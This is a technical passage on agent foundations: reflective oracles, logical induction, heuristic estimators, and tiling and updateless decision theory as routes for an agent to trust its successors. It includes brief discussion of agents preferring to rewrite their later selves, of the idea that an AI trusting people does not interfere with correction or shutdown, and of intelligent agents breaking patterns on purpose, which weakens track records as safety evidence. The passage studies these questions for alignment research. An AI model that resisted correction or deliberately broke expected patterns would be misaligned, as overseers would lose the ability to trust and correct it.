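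Suppose a program M queries O on whether M outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs the opposite of O's answer. If O answers 1 with probability a, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

- If 1 − a is above ½, O must answer 1. Then a = 1 and 1 − a = 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − a is below ½, O must answer 0. Then a = 0 and 1 − a = 1, again a contradiction.

So 1 − a is ½, and O returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. If M queries O about 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives 1 − a = 0.3, so O returns 1 with probability 0.7. In the 2013 assignment of probabilities to sentences, "my probability is below 0.5" must have probability ½ for a similar reason.

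Some programs may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops. The oracle treats M as if it output 1 with some probability q between 0.3 and 0.5. The definition does not determine q, but the oracle has to use the same q in all its answers about M.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the choices match, and player 2 wins 1 if they differ. Two deterministic players cannot both predict each other and play well, because the one about to lose would switch its choice.

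Fallenstein and colleagues build an agent that consults the oracle only once. Let 1 stand for heads and 0 for tails, and let u(1) and u(0) be the agent's expected winnings from each. The agent has the code of a comparison program E, which outputs 1 with probability

½ · (1 + u(1) − u(0)).

An agent's comparison program E outputs 1 with probability above ½ exactly if heads is better than tails. The agent asks the oracle O whether this probability is above ½, and plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Each agent's comparison program refers to the other agent's code, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows.

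Let p be the probability that player 1 plays heads, and q the probability that player 2 does.

1. Player 1 wins with probability q by playing heads and 1 − q by playing tails. Player 1's comparison program therefore outputs 1 with probability ½ · (1 + q − (1 − q)) = q.
2. Player 2 wins with probability 1 − p by playing heads and p by playing tails, so player 2's comparison program outputs 1 with probability 1 − p.
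3. If q is above ½, the oracle makes player 1 play heads, so p = 1. Then 1 − p = 0, player 2 plays tails, and q = 0, a contradiction.
4. If q is below ½, player 1 plays tails, so p = 0. Then 1 − p = 1, player 2 plays heads, and q = 1, also a contradiction. Hence q = ½.
5. If p were above ½, player 2 would always play tails, and if p were below ½, player 2 would always play heads. Neither fits q = ½, so p = ½ as well.

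Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in games with any finite number of players, agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of such a game arises from some reflective oracle. The players here are ordinary programs inside the world, whereas game theory usually lists them separately from the rest of the game.

The result applies equally to good and bad equilibria. If both players instead win 1 whenever their choices match, the comparison programs output 1 with probabilities q and p, and three solutions are consistent: both play heads, both play tails, or both choose at random. In the last case they win only half the time. The oracle, rather than anything in the agents, determines which solution they reach.

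### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof uses the same generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem as the 2013 result.

1. A candidate consists of two tables. The first gives, for each question, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The second gives, for each program at each stage of its run, the probability that it will output 1.
2. An acceptable revision of the first table answers 1 if the old second table puts the program's probability above p, and 0 if it puts it below p. If the two are equal, any entry is acceptable.
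3. An acceptable revision of the second table looks one step ahead. If the program has just stopped, the entry is 1 or 0 according to its output. After an ordinary step, it is the old entry for the program's next state. After a coin toss or an oracle call, it is the average of the old entries for the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Every candidate has an acceptable revision, any average of two acceptable revisions is acceptable, and limits preserve acceptability. The theorem then gives a candidate that is an acceptable revision of itself, and its first table is a reflective oracle.

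Without the freedom in step 2, the program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer would rule out any solution. Step 3 also allows any number as the entry for a program that stays in one state forever, because it requires only that the entry equal itself. The button machine's equation EU(wait) = EU(wait) left the value of waiting undetermined in the same way.

### Computable in the limit

Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge to the oracle's answers. A user can stop the program at any time and take its current guess, but does not know how close that guess is to the oracle's answer.

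The program searches through partial tables. A table at level k covers the first k questions and contains only multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. The search runs the programs in those questions for at most k steps and rejects the table if it conflicts with their outputs so far. Otherwise, it tries to extend the table to level k + 1, and backtracks if every extension fails. Since a reflective oracle exists, some path continues forever. Each level has finitely many tables, so the entries at each level settle after finitely many revisions.

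No program can calculate the oracle's answers to a known accuracy. If a program could calculate them to within ⅓, a second program could use the same method to calculate the oracle's answer about itself and output the opposite. Because the second program wouldn't ask the oracle, its output would be certain, and the oracle's answer about it would have to be a certain 0 or a certain 1. With an error below ⅓, the second program could tell which, so it would contradict the oracle.

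The search is also too slow to be practical, since there are about 10³⁰ possible tables for the first ten questions. Fallenstein and colleagues offer a better method for finite sets of questions whose programs consult the oracle only about questions in the same set, and only a limited number of times. The problem then becomes a finite game, which any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can solve.

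### Agents that learn about each other

In the pennies example, each agent knows the game and the other's program. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, study agents that have to learn both. They fix a reflective oracle and consider the class of all environments that programs with access to it can generate. When a program may run forever, the oracle fills in the missing probabilities. This class contains all computable environments, and with a suitable oracle, every environment in it is computable in the limit.

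Two results solve the grain of truth problem for this class. First, the class contains a predictor that gives every member a positive weight. The predictor's program obtains its own code and queries the oracle about its own predictions when it rescales the weights. Second, every environment in the class has an optimal strategy that a program with the same oracle can carry out. The program compares actions through the oracle, as in matching pennies. Approximate calculation would not be enough because it cannot detect an exact tie. A world that contains several such agents is therefore among each agent's hypotheses.

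Earlier theorems had suggested that no rich class could have this property. John Nachbar showed that four plausible conditions on a class of strategies cannot all hold. The oracle class violates one of them, that every randomised strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class. Dean Foster and Peyton Young added small random real numbers to the payoffs of games such as matching pennies. Exact ties then almost never occur, so rational players do not randomise and cannot learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle's freedom in handling programs that never halt can create exact ties. The theorems are therefore compatible, but convergence depends on excluding payoff changes that look harmless.

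What the agents learn depends on whether they know the rules. In a known, repeated game, Bayesian agents eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care mostly about the next round, they end up choosing nearly at random. Wyeth and colleagues show that the agents don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, contrary to an earlier claim by Leike and colleagues.

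A Bayesian agent that does not know the game can keep playing a poor strategy forever. In an example from Leike and colleagues, player 1 repeats "heads, heads, tails" forever while player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and could win all of them by always playing heads. But each player began with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would end all rewards forever, so neither ever tests this belief and learns that it is false.

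More exploration solves the problem. Under Thompson sampling, an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this in an unknown computable game, the probability that each plays within any chosen margin of a best response approaches 1. The agents don't need to know at first that the others exist. They may still be wrong about situations that never arise.

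### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own later behaviour instead of assuming that this behaviour will be optimal. It has one weighted mixture of hypotheses about the environment and another about its own strategy. For each action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

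Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's actual strategy was among the strategies it considered, but they did not construct a class of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that it is true for the oracle class, so the agent can have a correct hypothesis about itself. The announcement *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem* describes this result as suggesting an embedded version of AIXI.

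The agent's behaviour should improve gradually. At first it looks one step ahead. Once it has learned to predict its own behaviour, its estimates assume a future self that looks one step ahead, so it in effect looks two steps ahead, then three, and so on. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this process leads to AIXI's behaviour for all reasonable classes of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves the conjecture with a counterexample that uses self-confirming fears like those of the two pennies players. The counterexample covers agents that plan any fixed number of steps ahead, with or without an oracle.

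*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also finds the original proof's assumptions unjustified and suggests having Self-AIXI sometimes explore at random. It proves, without those assumptions, that the modified agent's performance eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best possible.

### Hypotheses about a whole universe

Self-AIXI still has separate beliefs about itself and its environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis is a program that generates the agent's actions together with its observations. The agent's own action can then be evidence about other agents.

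In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, suppose an agent believes with probability s that its opponent will make the same choice as it does. Cooperating is then worth 2s, and defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, so the agent cooperates if s is above ¾. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues defect whatever the opponent's probability of cooperating, because they consider only what an action causes. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about its opponent's, and the framework assumes that it should. The framework also gives a reason to expect such links between agents, because its prior favours short programs and a universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with unrelated agents.

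The main convergence result assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the true universe has positive weight. The agents then approach a state in which each acts optimally by its own beliefs and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, because beliefs about untried actions can remain false, as with the two pennies players.

To show that the assumption can hold, the paper extends reflective oracles to whole universes and introduces an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This predictor averages over programs that can consult an oracle about the predictor itself.

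| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | about the output of any program | about the inductor's own next prediction |
| Programs that never stop | oracle assigns the missing probability | missing probability is left out |
| Prior weights | can differ between agents | the same for all agents |
| Planning | unlimited horizon | finite horizon, which may grow over time |

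The inductor is closer to a trained prediction model, and its predictions do not depend on arbitrary choices about programs that never halt. However, a program may consult it only a limited number of times for each bit of output. Agents that use it come close to the same kind of equilibrium if they plan further ahead and more accurately over time.

Bennett, who advocates a rival theory, objects in *No Selves, No Consciousness* (2026) that the length of a program, and therefore the prior, depends on the programming language. In the long run, the choice of language matters little for prediction, since any positive weight on the truth is enough. It matters much more for behaviour, because a bad prior can keep an agent from ever testing a false fear.

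Bennett also argues that an agent needs a visible way to bind its future self to be trustworthy to others, and that being able to predict itself is not enough. In his model of a trust game, there is no trust in equilibrium without such a commitment. The model uses standard equilibrium theory, in which an agent's choice is not evidence about what similar agents will choose, so it does not rule out the cooperation described above. However, that cooperation requires the agents to believe that they are similar, while trust based on a commitment does not require this belief.

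### Judging a successor with an oracle

These constructions give an agent a single set of hypotheses that includes worlds containing the agent and others like it, which the earlier models could not provide. An agent can also query its reflective oracle about a successor's program before running the program. It needs no reflection principle to do this, so Löb's theorem does not prevent it.

However, the oracle's answers help little when the goal has no deadline. A program might check each day in turn and output 1 once it finds a button press. If the button is never pressed, the program runs forever, and the oracle may treat it as certain to output 1. The oracle can therefore answer that a press is certain even when the agent puts it off forever, as in the procrastination paradox. The learning theorems avoid this case by giving later rewards less and less weight.

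The agent also receives probabilities from the oracle without any argument it could check, so its trust in a successor rests entirely on the oracle. Because the successor uses the same oracle, it is no more capable than the agent in the relevant sense. The agent can look up what the successor is likely to do, so the model does not satisfy the Vingean principle.

Wyeth and colleagues themselves find it hard to justify the assumption that separate agents share one oracle. They consider the assumption more reasonable when applied to a single agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings. Their convergence results should still apply if the real environment uses no oracle, but the agent's calculations need one. A physical machine could only approximate the oracle, with errors of unknown size.

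## Trusting one's future beliefs under limited computation

No machine can compute a reflective oracle or the 2013 assignment of probabilities to sentences. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that a machine could, in principle, run. It gives every logical sentence a probability, revises these probabilities day by day, and comes to trust its later probabilities more than its present ones.

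The ordinary laws of probability do not allow such revision. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and the laws require φ to be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys them must therefore already know the digit, but an agent inspecting a successor's code will be unsure of many such facts.

### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which a share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price on day n, written ℙₙ(φ), serves as the probability of φ. A slow "deductive process" publishes theorems. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Good prices should predict which theorems this process will publish.

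Traders are programs that bet against the prices. On day n, a trader computes how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, and its running time must be polynomial in n. Its orders may depend on that day's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price never causes a sudden change in an order.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem is published on day t, each share is worth $1. The trader then keeps gaining 50 cents a day, with no limit on the total, although it never had more than 50 × t cents at risk. Such a trader exploits the market. More exactly, a trader's cash and shares have a possible value for each day n and each assignment of truth values that fits the theorems published by day n. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

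A trader can profit without holding shares in any provable sentence. If each share pays $1 when its sentence is true, and "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is, then ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10, because at least one of the two sentences must be true.

A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits. The classical defence of the laws of probability uses a stricter standard, that no set of bets should guarantee a loss. Only a reasoner who knows all of logic can meet this standard.

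### How the algorithm sets prices

1. The algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders by pairing every program with every polynomial and stopping a program when it exceeds its time. By day n, the first n traders take part.
2. Each trader gets copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The algorithm scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget.
3. It adds up the orders of all the copies, giving the copy of trader k with budget b the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. If any single trader exploits the market, so does this combined trader.
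4. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The combined trader's gains over all days total less than $1, so it does not exploit the market, and therefore no polynomial-time trader does.

Continuity ensures that the search in step 4 succeeds. The argument uses a rule that raises the price of each sentence the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of each it would sell, within the limits of 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The 2013 existence proof also used a fixed point but gave no way to find it. Here a small error in the prices is harmless and each day's orders concern only finitely many sentences, so the algorithm can try one set of rational prices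 after another until one works. The search is extremely slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use.

Most of their theorems rest on the idea that if an efficient program can detect a pattern in the truth values of sentences, and the prices keep failing to reflect it, some trader will exploit the market. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then ℙₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2 although PA has no general proof of this. PA can still prove it for each input with a proof that traces the program's run. For large n, the inductor is nearly certain of the nth case by day n, perhaps long before the run would finish.

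### Knowing its own prices

Since the prices are computable, arithmetic can describe them, and the inductor has prices for sentences about its own prices. Let φ₁, φ₂, … again be a sequence that a program can write down quickly, let a and b be two probabilities, and let δₙ be a margin that shrinks to 0 and is easy to compute. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

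- if ℙₙ(φₙ) lies between a + δₙ and b − δₙ, the inductor gives "a < ℙₙ(φₙ) < b" a probability above 1 − εₙ;
- if ℙₙ(φₙ) lies below a − δₙ or above b + δₙ, it gives that sentence a probability below εₙ.

This is close to the 2013 reflection schema, with near certainty in place of certainty. The theorem gives no guarantee for prices within δₙ of a or b, where the prices of liar-like sentences end up.

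For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this price approaches 80 cents as n grows. If the price were 70 cents on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on those days, and a trader could keep buying shares for 70 cents that later pay $1. If it were 90 cents on infinitely many days, χₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could keep selling worthless shares for 90 cents. The continuity requirement rules out traders that switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, because such a trader would leave no workable price.

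In the 2013 assignment, the probability of a sentence like this could differ from the threshold by an infinitesimal. An inductor's prices are ordinary rational numbers, and each χₙ is either true or false. For example, it is true at a price of 0.7999 and false at 0.8001. No efficient trader can profit by guessing whether the next one will be true. The proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ also keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80%.

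### Confidence in the axioms

For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that an inductor for PA assigns on day n to the statement "no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from PA" approaches 1 as n grows. PA can prove each of these statements by checking every proof up to that length. When f grows fast, this check is far too long to carry out, but the statements are quick to write down, so the inductor learns the pattern.

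An inductor for PA also comes to trust that a stronger theory, such as ZFC, has no contradictions within bounded proof lengths, provided the theory is consistent. But given an efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, the inductor's probability on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent approaches 1, even if the shortest contradictions are very long.

PA neither proves nor refutes the unbounded statement "PA is consistent", and an inductor's probability for such a sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor therefore grows confident of every bounded case without becoming certain of the generalisation. The 2013 assignment had a similar fault, since it failed the Gaifman condition. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can have coherent probabilities in the limit and also become certain of every generalisation whose instances all hold.

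A deadline can keep the button machine from waiting forever. Suppose the machine never presses, but PA cannot prove this. The inductor will always assign some probability to a press on an unspecified later day. But its probability on day n for a press within the next f(n) days approaches 0 for every computable f. A machine that waits only when a press before such a deadline looks likely must therefore eventually press.

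### Trusting later prices

Let f(n) be a day later than n that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). For example, f(n) can be 2ⁿ, so the later prices may take far more computation than the present ones.

One theorem is that, as n grows, ℙₙ(φₙ) comes arbitrarily close to the inductor's day-n expectation of ℙ_f(n)(φₙ), the sentence's price on a later day. If the inductor gives probability 0.25 to a later price of 0.9 and 0.75 to a later price of 0.2, today's price should be about 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375. An ordinary Bayesian's current beliefs also match its expectation of its later beliefs, but those later beliefs come from new observations, while the inductor's come from thinking longer.

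Roughly stated, the self-trust theorem is that the inductor's present probability for φ, given that its later price for φ will be above 0.8, is about 0.8 or more. In the example, the later price exceeds 0.8 with probability 0.25, so the probability that φ is true and the later price exceeds 0.8 must be at least about 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. If the inductor expects φ to hold 90% of the time when the later price is 0.9, that probability is 0.225, which satisfies the requirement. The inductor now thinks φ is more likely false than true, but it would trust a high later price for φ without knowing the reasons for it.

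The exact theorem replaces "the later price exceeds 0.8" with a weight w. The weight is 0 for later prices up to 0.8, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 at 0.8 + δₙ. If δₙ is 0.01, a later price of 0.803 has a weight of 0.3. Write [φₙ] for the number that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, and Eₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n. Then

Eₙ(w · [φₙ]) ≥ 0.8 · Eₙ(w) − eₙ,

where the error eₙ shrinks to 0. Any other threshold works as well as 0.8. The reasoning behind the theorem has two steps:

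1. On day f(n) the inductor knows its own price for φₙ almost exactly, and so it knows w. A bet that pays w dollars if φₙ is true is then worth about w times that price. This is at least 0.8w, because w is 0 unless the price is above 0.8.
2. Consider buying that bet and selling a bet that pays 0.8w dollars in any case. On day f(n) the combination is worth at least about 0. If its price on day n were repeatedly well below 0, a trader could take it on then, reverse the trade on day f(n) and profit without limit. So its price on day n must also be at least about 0.

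The gradual weight matters because of sentences like "my price on day f(n) is below 0.8". This sentence is false if the later price is above 0.8, so the inductor should give it probability 0 on that condition, but a sharp version of the theorem would require 0.8. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls the sharp version undesirable and notes that inductors do not satisfy it. The actual theorem gives the inductor only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. For this sentence, the later price exceeds 0.8 by at most a vanishing fraction of δₙ, so the expected weight shrinks to 0 and both sides of the inequality are close to 0. Van Fraassen's principle lacks this tolerance because it uses the exact value of tomorrow's credence.

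### Why Löb's theorem does not forbid this

Löb's theorem applies to a theory that proves "if φ is provable, then φ", whereas an inductor's self-trust is an inequality between probabilities that allows for error and that the inductor does not have to prove. Repeating Löb's argument for an inductor would require a sentence meaning "if my price on day f(n) is at least 0.8, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to "my price on day f(n) is below 0.8". In Löb's proof, trust makes the corresponding sentence provable, and 0 = 1 follows. For the inductor, a price near 1 would make the sentence false, so traders would sell it until its price returned to about 0.8. The inductor therefore never becomes certain of the sentence, and the argument cannot reach 0 = 1.

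An inductor for PA lacks the form of trust that Löb's theorem rules out. In the limit, it assigns positive probability to "PA proves 0 = 1" and probability 0 to 0 = 1, so its conditional probability for 0 = 1, given that PA proves 0 = 1, is also 0. The inductor does trust the result of a computation that ends on a definite day, but Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this limited trust. For each particular m, PA itself proves "if 0 = 1 has a proof of at most m symbols, then 0 = 1".

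### No guarantee on any given day

All these theorems describe what happens as n grows. Someone could set every price on day 23 to 0, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because changing the prices on finitely many days never makes a market exploitable. A program also cannot calculate how long to wait. Suppose it could compute, for every sentence φ and every margin of error, a day after which the price of φ stays within that margin of 1 if φ is a theorem. It could then decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible for a theory with enough arithmetic. An agent has to decide on some particular day whether to hand over control, and the theorems give no guarantee about the prices on that day.

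The theorems also concern only beliefs. The algorithm makes no decisions, not even about which questions to process next, so an agent that uses it needs a separate rule for acting. The trust theorem covers only the same algorithm running undisturbed for longer, not a successor with a different program or a later version whose memory someone has altered.

Within these limits, logical induction, unlike reflective oracles, allows a reasoner to trust the conclusions of a later version of itself that can have far more computing power, without being able to predict those conclusions. This meets the Vingean principle, at least for beliefs.

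### Arguments nobody has read yet

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, 2022) proposes "heuristic estimators", programs that estimate quantities from arguments weaker than proofs. With these programs, trust in an estimate would depend on the arguments behind it instead of when it was made. A heuristic estimator treats two quantities as independent unless an argument shows otherwise. For example, about one number in 14 near a million is prime, so the default estimate of the chance that n and n + 2 are both prime is about one in 190. The observation that n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even doubles this to about one in 95. A further argument about division by 3 lowers it to about one in 127.

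An estimator that trusts itself would raise its estimate for φ to 0.8 as soon as it learned that reading a particular argument would have that effect. This is a much weaker commitment than accepting φ because of an unseen proof, since later arguments can still change the estimate. Such self-trust would be more useful to an agent than an inductor's, because it would apply to a particular argument now.

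An estimator that accepts arguments without reading them would also be easier to mislead with a one-sided selection. Even an estimator that reads them would set its estimate for the primes too high if someone mentioned only the argument about odd and even numbers. Christiano, Neyman and Xu leave open whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones, and they knew of no candidate with all the properties they wanted. Unlike logical induction, this kind of self-trust so far has no algorithm or proof.

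### Two inductors

In a description of his current research, Demski asks when one inductor should trust another. The first inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and the second represents the progress of AI. He wants to find conditions under which people can justifiably trust AI systems. He has set aside much of his earlier work on ideal decision theory for this question because he wants a model closer to what happens at the leading AI companies. Another version of the description starts with an agent that has to trust itself, which Demski considers a simpler but still difficult case.

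The self-trust proof does not carry over to two inductors. It relies on a trader that can buy on day n and sell on day f(n) in the same market, and the first inductor's traders cannot sell at the second's prices. But if they can see those prices, they can copy them. If copying keeps making money on sentences that the deductive process later settles, the first inductor's prices will come to reflect the information in the second's prices.

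That kind of trust needs feedback, but some of the most important questions, such as whether a system will remain safe indefinitely, may never receive any. Knowing that the other system is a logical inductor does not make up for missing feedback, because a logical inductor may have any prices on finitely many days. A good record is also weaker evidence when it belongs to an agent because, as Demski points out, intelligent agents can break patterns that would otherwise hold reliably, and often do so on purpose.

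## Trust as having no wish to change one's later self

A logical inductor comes to trust its later prices, but it makes no decisions. An agent that hands over control to its later versions needs to judge what they will do. Demski and colleagues therefore define trust in terms of two decisions, one by a "trustor" and one by a "trustee", who may be the same agent at different times. The trustor trusts the trustee if it does not prefer to modify the trustee when given the opportunity.

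Under this definition, whether an agent trusts its later self depends on which modifications it can make. An agent that could only change its successor's color would count as trusting almost any successor. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier versions of an agent trust later ones even when the earlier versions could remove those properties. Any other property that the argument relies on must also tile, so the results usually concern a whole agent design.

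So far, trusting a successor has meant accepting that what it proves is true. Here it means having no wish to change the successor, and an agent can have either kind of trust without the other. If tomorrow's version of the button machine proves only truths but has the goal of keeping the button unpressed, today's machine can accept all its theorems and still prefer to rewrite it. If today's machine does not accept some of its successor's proofs, but every available change would make a press less likely, it has no wish to change the successor and so trusts it in the new sense. This kind of trust requires only a comparison of expected utilities. The agent needs no reflection principle, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

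The definition also covers trust between people and machines. People can trust an AI system if they would have no cause to wish it were different. An AI system that trusts people has no wish to interfere when they decide to correct it or shut it down.

### Stability without quality

In an older argument, Schmidhuber and Steve Omohundro held that an agent should not want to change its utility function, because a later self with a different one would score lower on the present one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) turned this into a theorem. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the result needs three assumptions: the agent judges future scenarios by its current utility function, it can predict how a modification would affect its later policy, and the reward function does not itself favor modifications. The second assumption is hard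 to meet when the later version is more capable than the agent.

The 2016 paper also explains that designers should not simply make an agent dislike every modification, because some are useful, such as one that speeds up the agent's computation and leaves its behaviour essentially the same.

An agent can also have no wish to change itself and still decide badly. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that follows causal decision theory, which judges actions only by what they cause. A rogue researcher inspects the agent's original source code, predicts that it will give in to blackmail, and blackmails it. The agent would be better off if it were the kind that refuses. But nothing it does now can change its original code, so it sees no benefit in rewriting itself, and it pays. Tiling is therefore at most a necessary condition for a good design.

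### Updateless decisions

Many decision rules do not even tile. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it $10. An agent that updates on heads before deciding will refuse, so before the toss it would want to change its later self so that it pays.

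Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the reason for the rewrite. The agent evaluates its options with its original beliefs (its prior), whatever it has observed since. It then does what it would have wanted to commit to, which in this case is to pay.

The theory has two versions. UDT 1.1 calculates the expected utility of each whole policy and follows the best one. UDT 1.0 chooses only the response to the present observation and treats the rest of its own policy as uncertain.

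The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second, though it always knows which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 chooses green both times. If UDT 1.0 gives probability p to the other press being red, its expected payoff in dollars is 5p for red and 10(1 − p) for green, so it presses red whenever p is above ⅔.

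### Two easy theorems

In the model of Demski and colleagues, a self-modifying action fixes the agent's responses to certain other observations. Each such action has an ordinary counterpart that looks the same from outside, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. A policy's "effective policy" replaces every self-modification with its pretended counterpart and includes the forced responses directly. It produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.

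The first theorem assumes policy fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The environment may penalize an agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++. Every tiling theorem needs some assumption of this kind, because otherwise the environment could reward agents for modifying themselves.

Given policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because any such policy has an effective policy without modifications, and by fairness the two have the same value.

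Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in one calculation, so no version of the agent has to trust a decision that another version hasn't made yet. Repeating the calculation at each step changes nothing, since each version already knows what the others will do. A powerful agent cannot realistically work this way, because it has to do new thinking in new situations.

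UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but it can have good reason to modify itself. Suppose that, at its first press, the agent gives probability 0.9 to pressing red the second time. Pressing red now then has an expected value of $4.50, and pressing green has an expected value of $1. An action that presses green now and forces green later is worth $10, so the agent prefers it.

The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming policy coordination. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in it must also look at least as good, taken singly, as the agent's own action. The proof is by contradiction:

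1. Suppose that at some observation UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one. Its policy then contains that action.
2. By policy fairness, the effective policy is worth as much overall.
3. By policy coordination, the ordinary action that the effective policy prescribes at this observation is at least as good as the modification, which contradicts step 1.

This theorem is also disappointing because the agent's trust in itself comes from an assumption that it already regards its own choices as good. The proof does not depend on how the agent reasons about its later decisions.

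### Faith in joint argmax

The third theorem replaces policy coordination with assumptions about that reasoning. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent chooses X or Y today and A or B tomorrow, and expects these utilities:

| | A tomorrow | B tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| X today | 10 | 4 |
| Y today | 8 | 2 |

It can also choose M, which looks like X from outside but rewires the agent so that it does A tomorrow. The theorem has five assumptions:

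- Limited self-modification: a modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it forces is not itself a modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: a modification is worth as much as its ordinary counterpart combined with the news that the agent's policy already contains the forced response. M is therefore worth as much as X followed by A, which is 10.
- Faith in joint argmax: the agent imagines that tomorrow it will do "whatever my search for the best pair of actions returns for tomorrow". The best ordinary action today, combined with this description, must be worth at least as much as the best particular pair.
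- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the response that is best for tomorrow on its own is also tomorrow's part of the best pair. This excludes traps like the red and green buttons.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will do whatever its maximisation returns, but it need not know what that is.

The proof compares M with the agent's ordinary actions:

1. By fine-grained fairness, M is worth as much as X followed by A.
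2. This is at most the value of the best pair whose first action is ordinary.
3. By faith in joint argmax, some ordinary action today is worth at least that much, given that tomorrow the agent does its part of the best pair.
4. By action coordination, "its part of the best pair" can become "whatever is best for tomorrow on its own".
5. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the agent is already certain that it will do this, so the condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of an ordinary action today, and M is worth no more.

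The argument depends mainly on step 3. If the agent gives A and B a probability of ½ each, then X is worth 7 and M is worth 10, as in the earlier example of quotation. The agent would therefore sacrifice up to 3 units of utility to rewire itself. Faith in joint argmax rules this case out by requiring the unquoted description to be worth at least 10.

Demski and colleagues present the theorem as Vingean because the agent need not know which action it will take. But they concede that the agent must estimate the value of that action as well as if it did know, which they call "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The concession could be stronger because, as in the earlier example, the value the agent gives the description is only an average over the actions it thinks it may take. So unless those actions tie in value, an agent with coherent probabilities can have this faith only if it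 knows what it will do.

The proof also relies on expectations about the agent's own expectations. The 2013 system of Christiano and his co-authors could give these a meaning, but no machine can compute that system.

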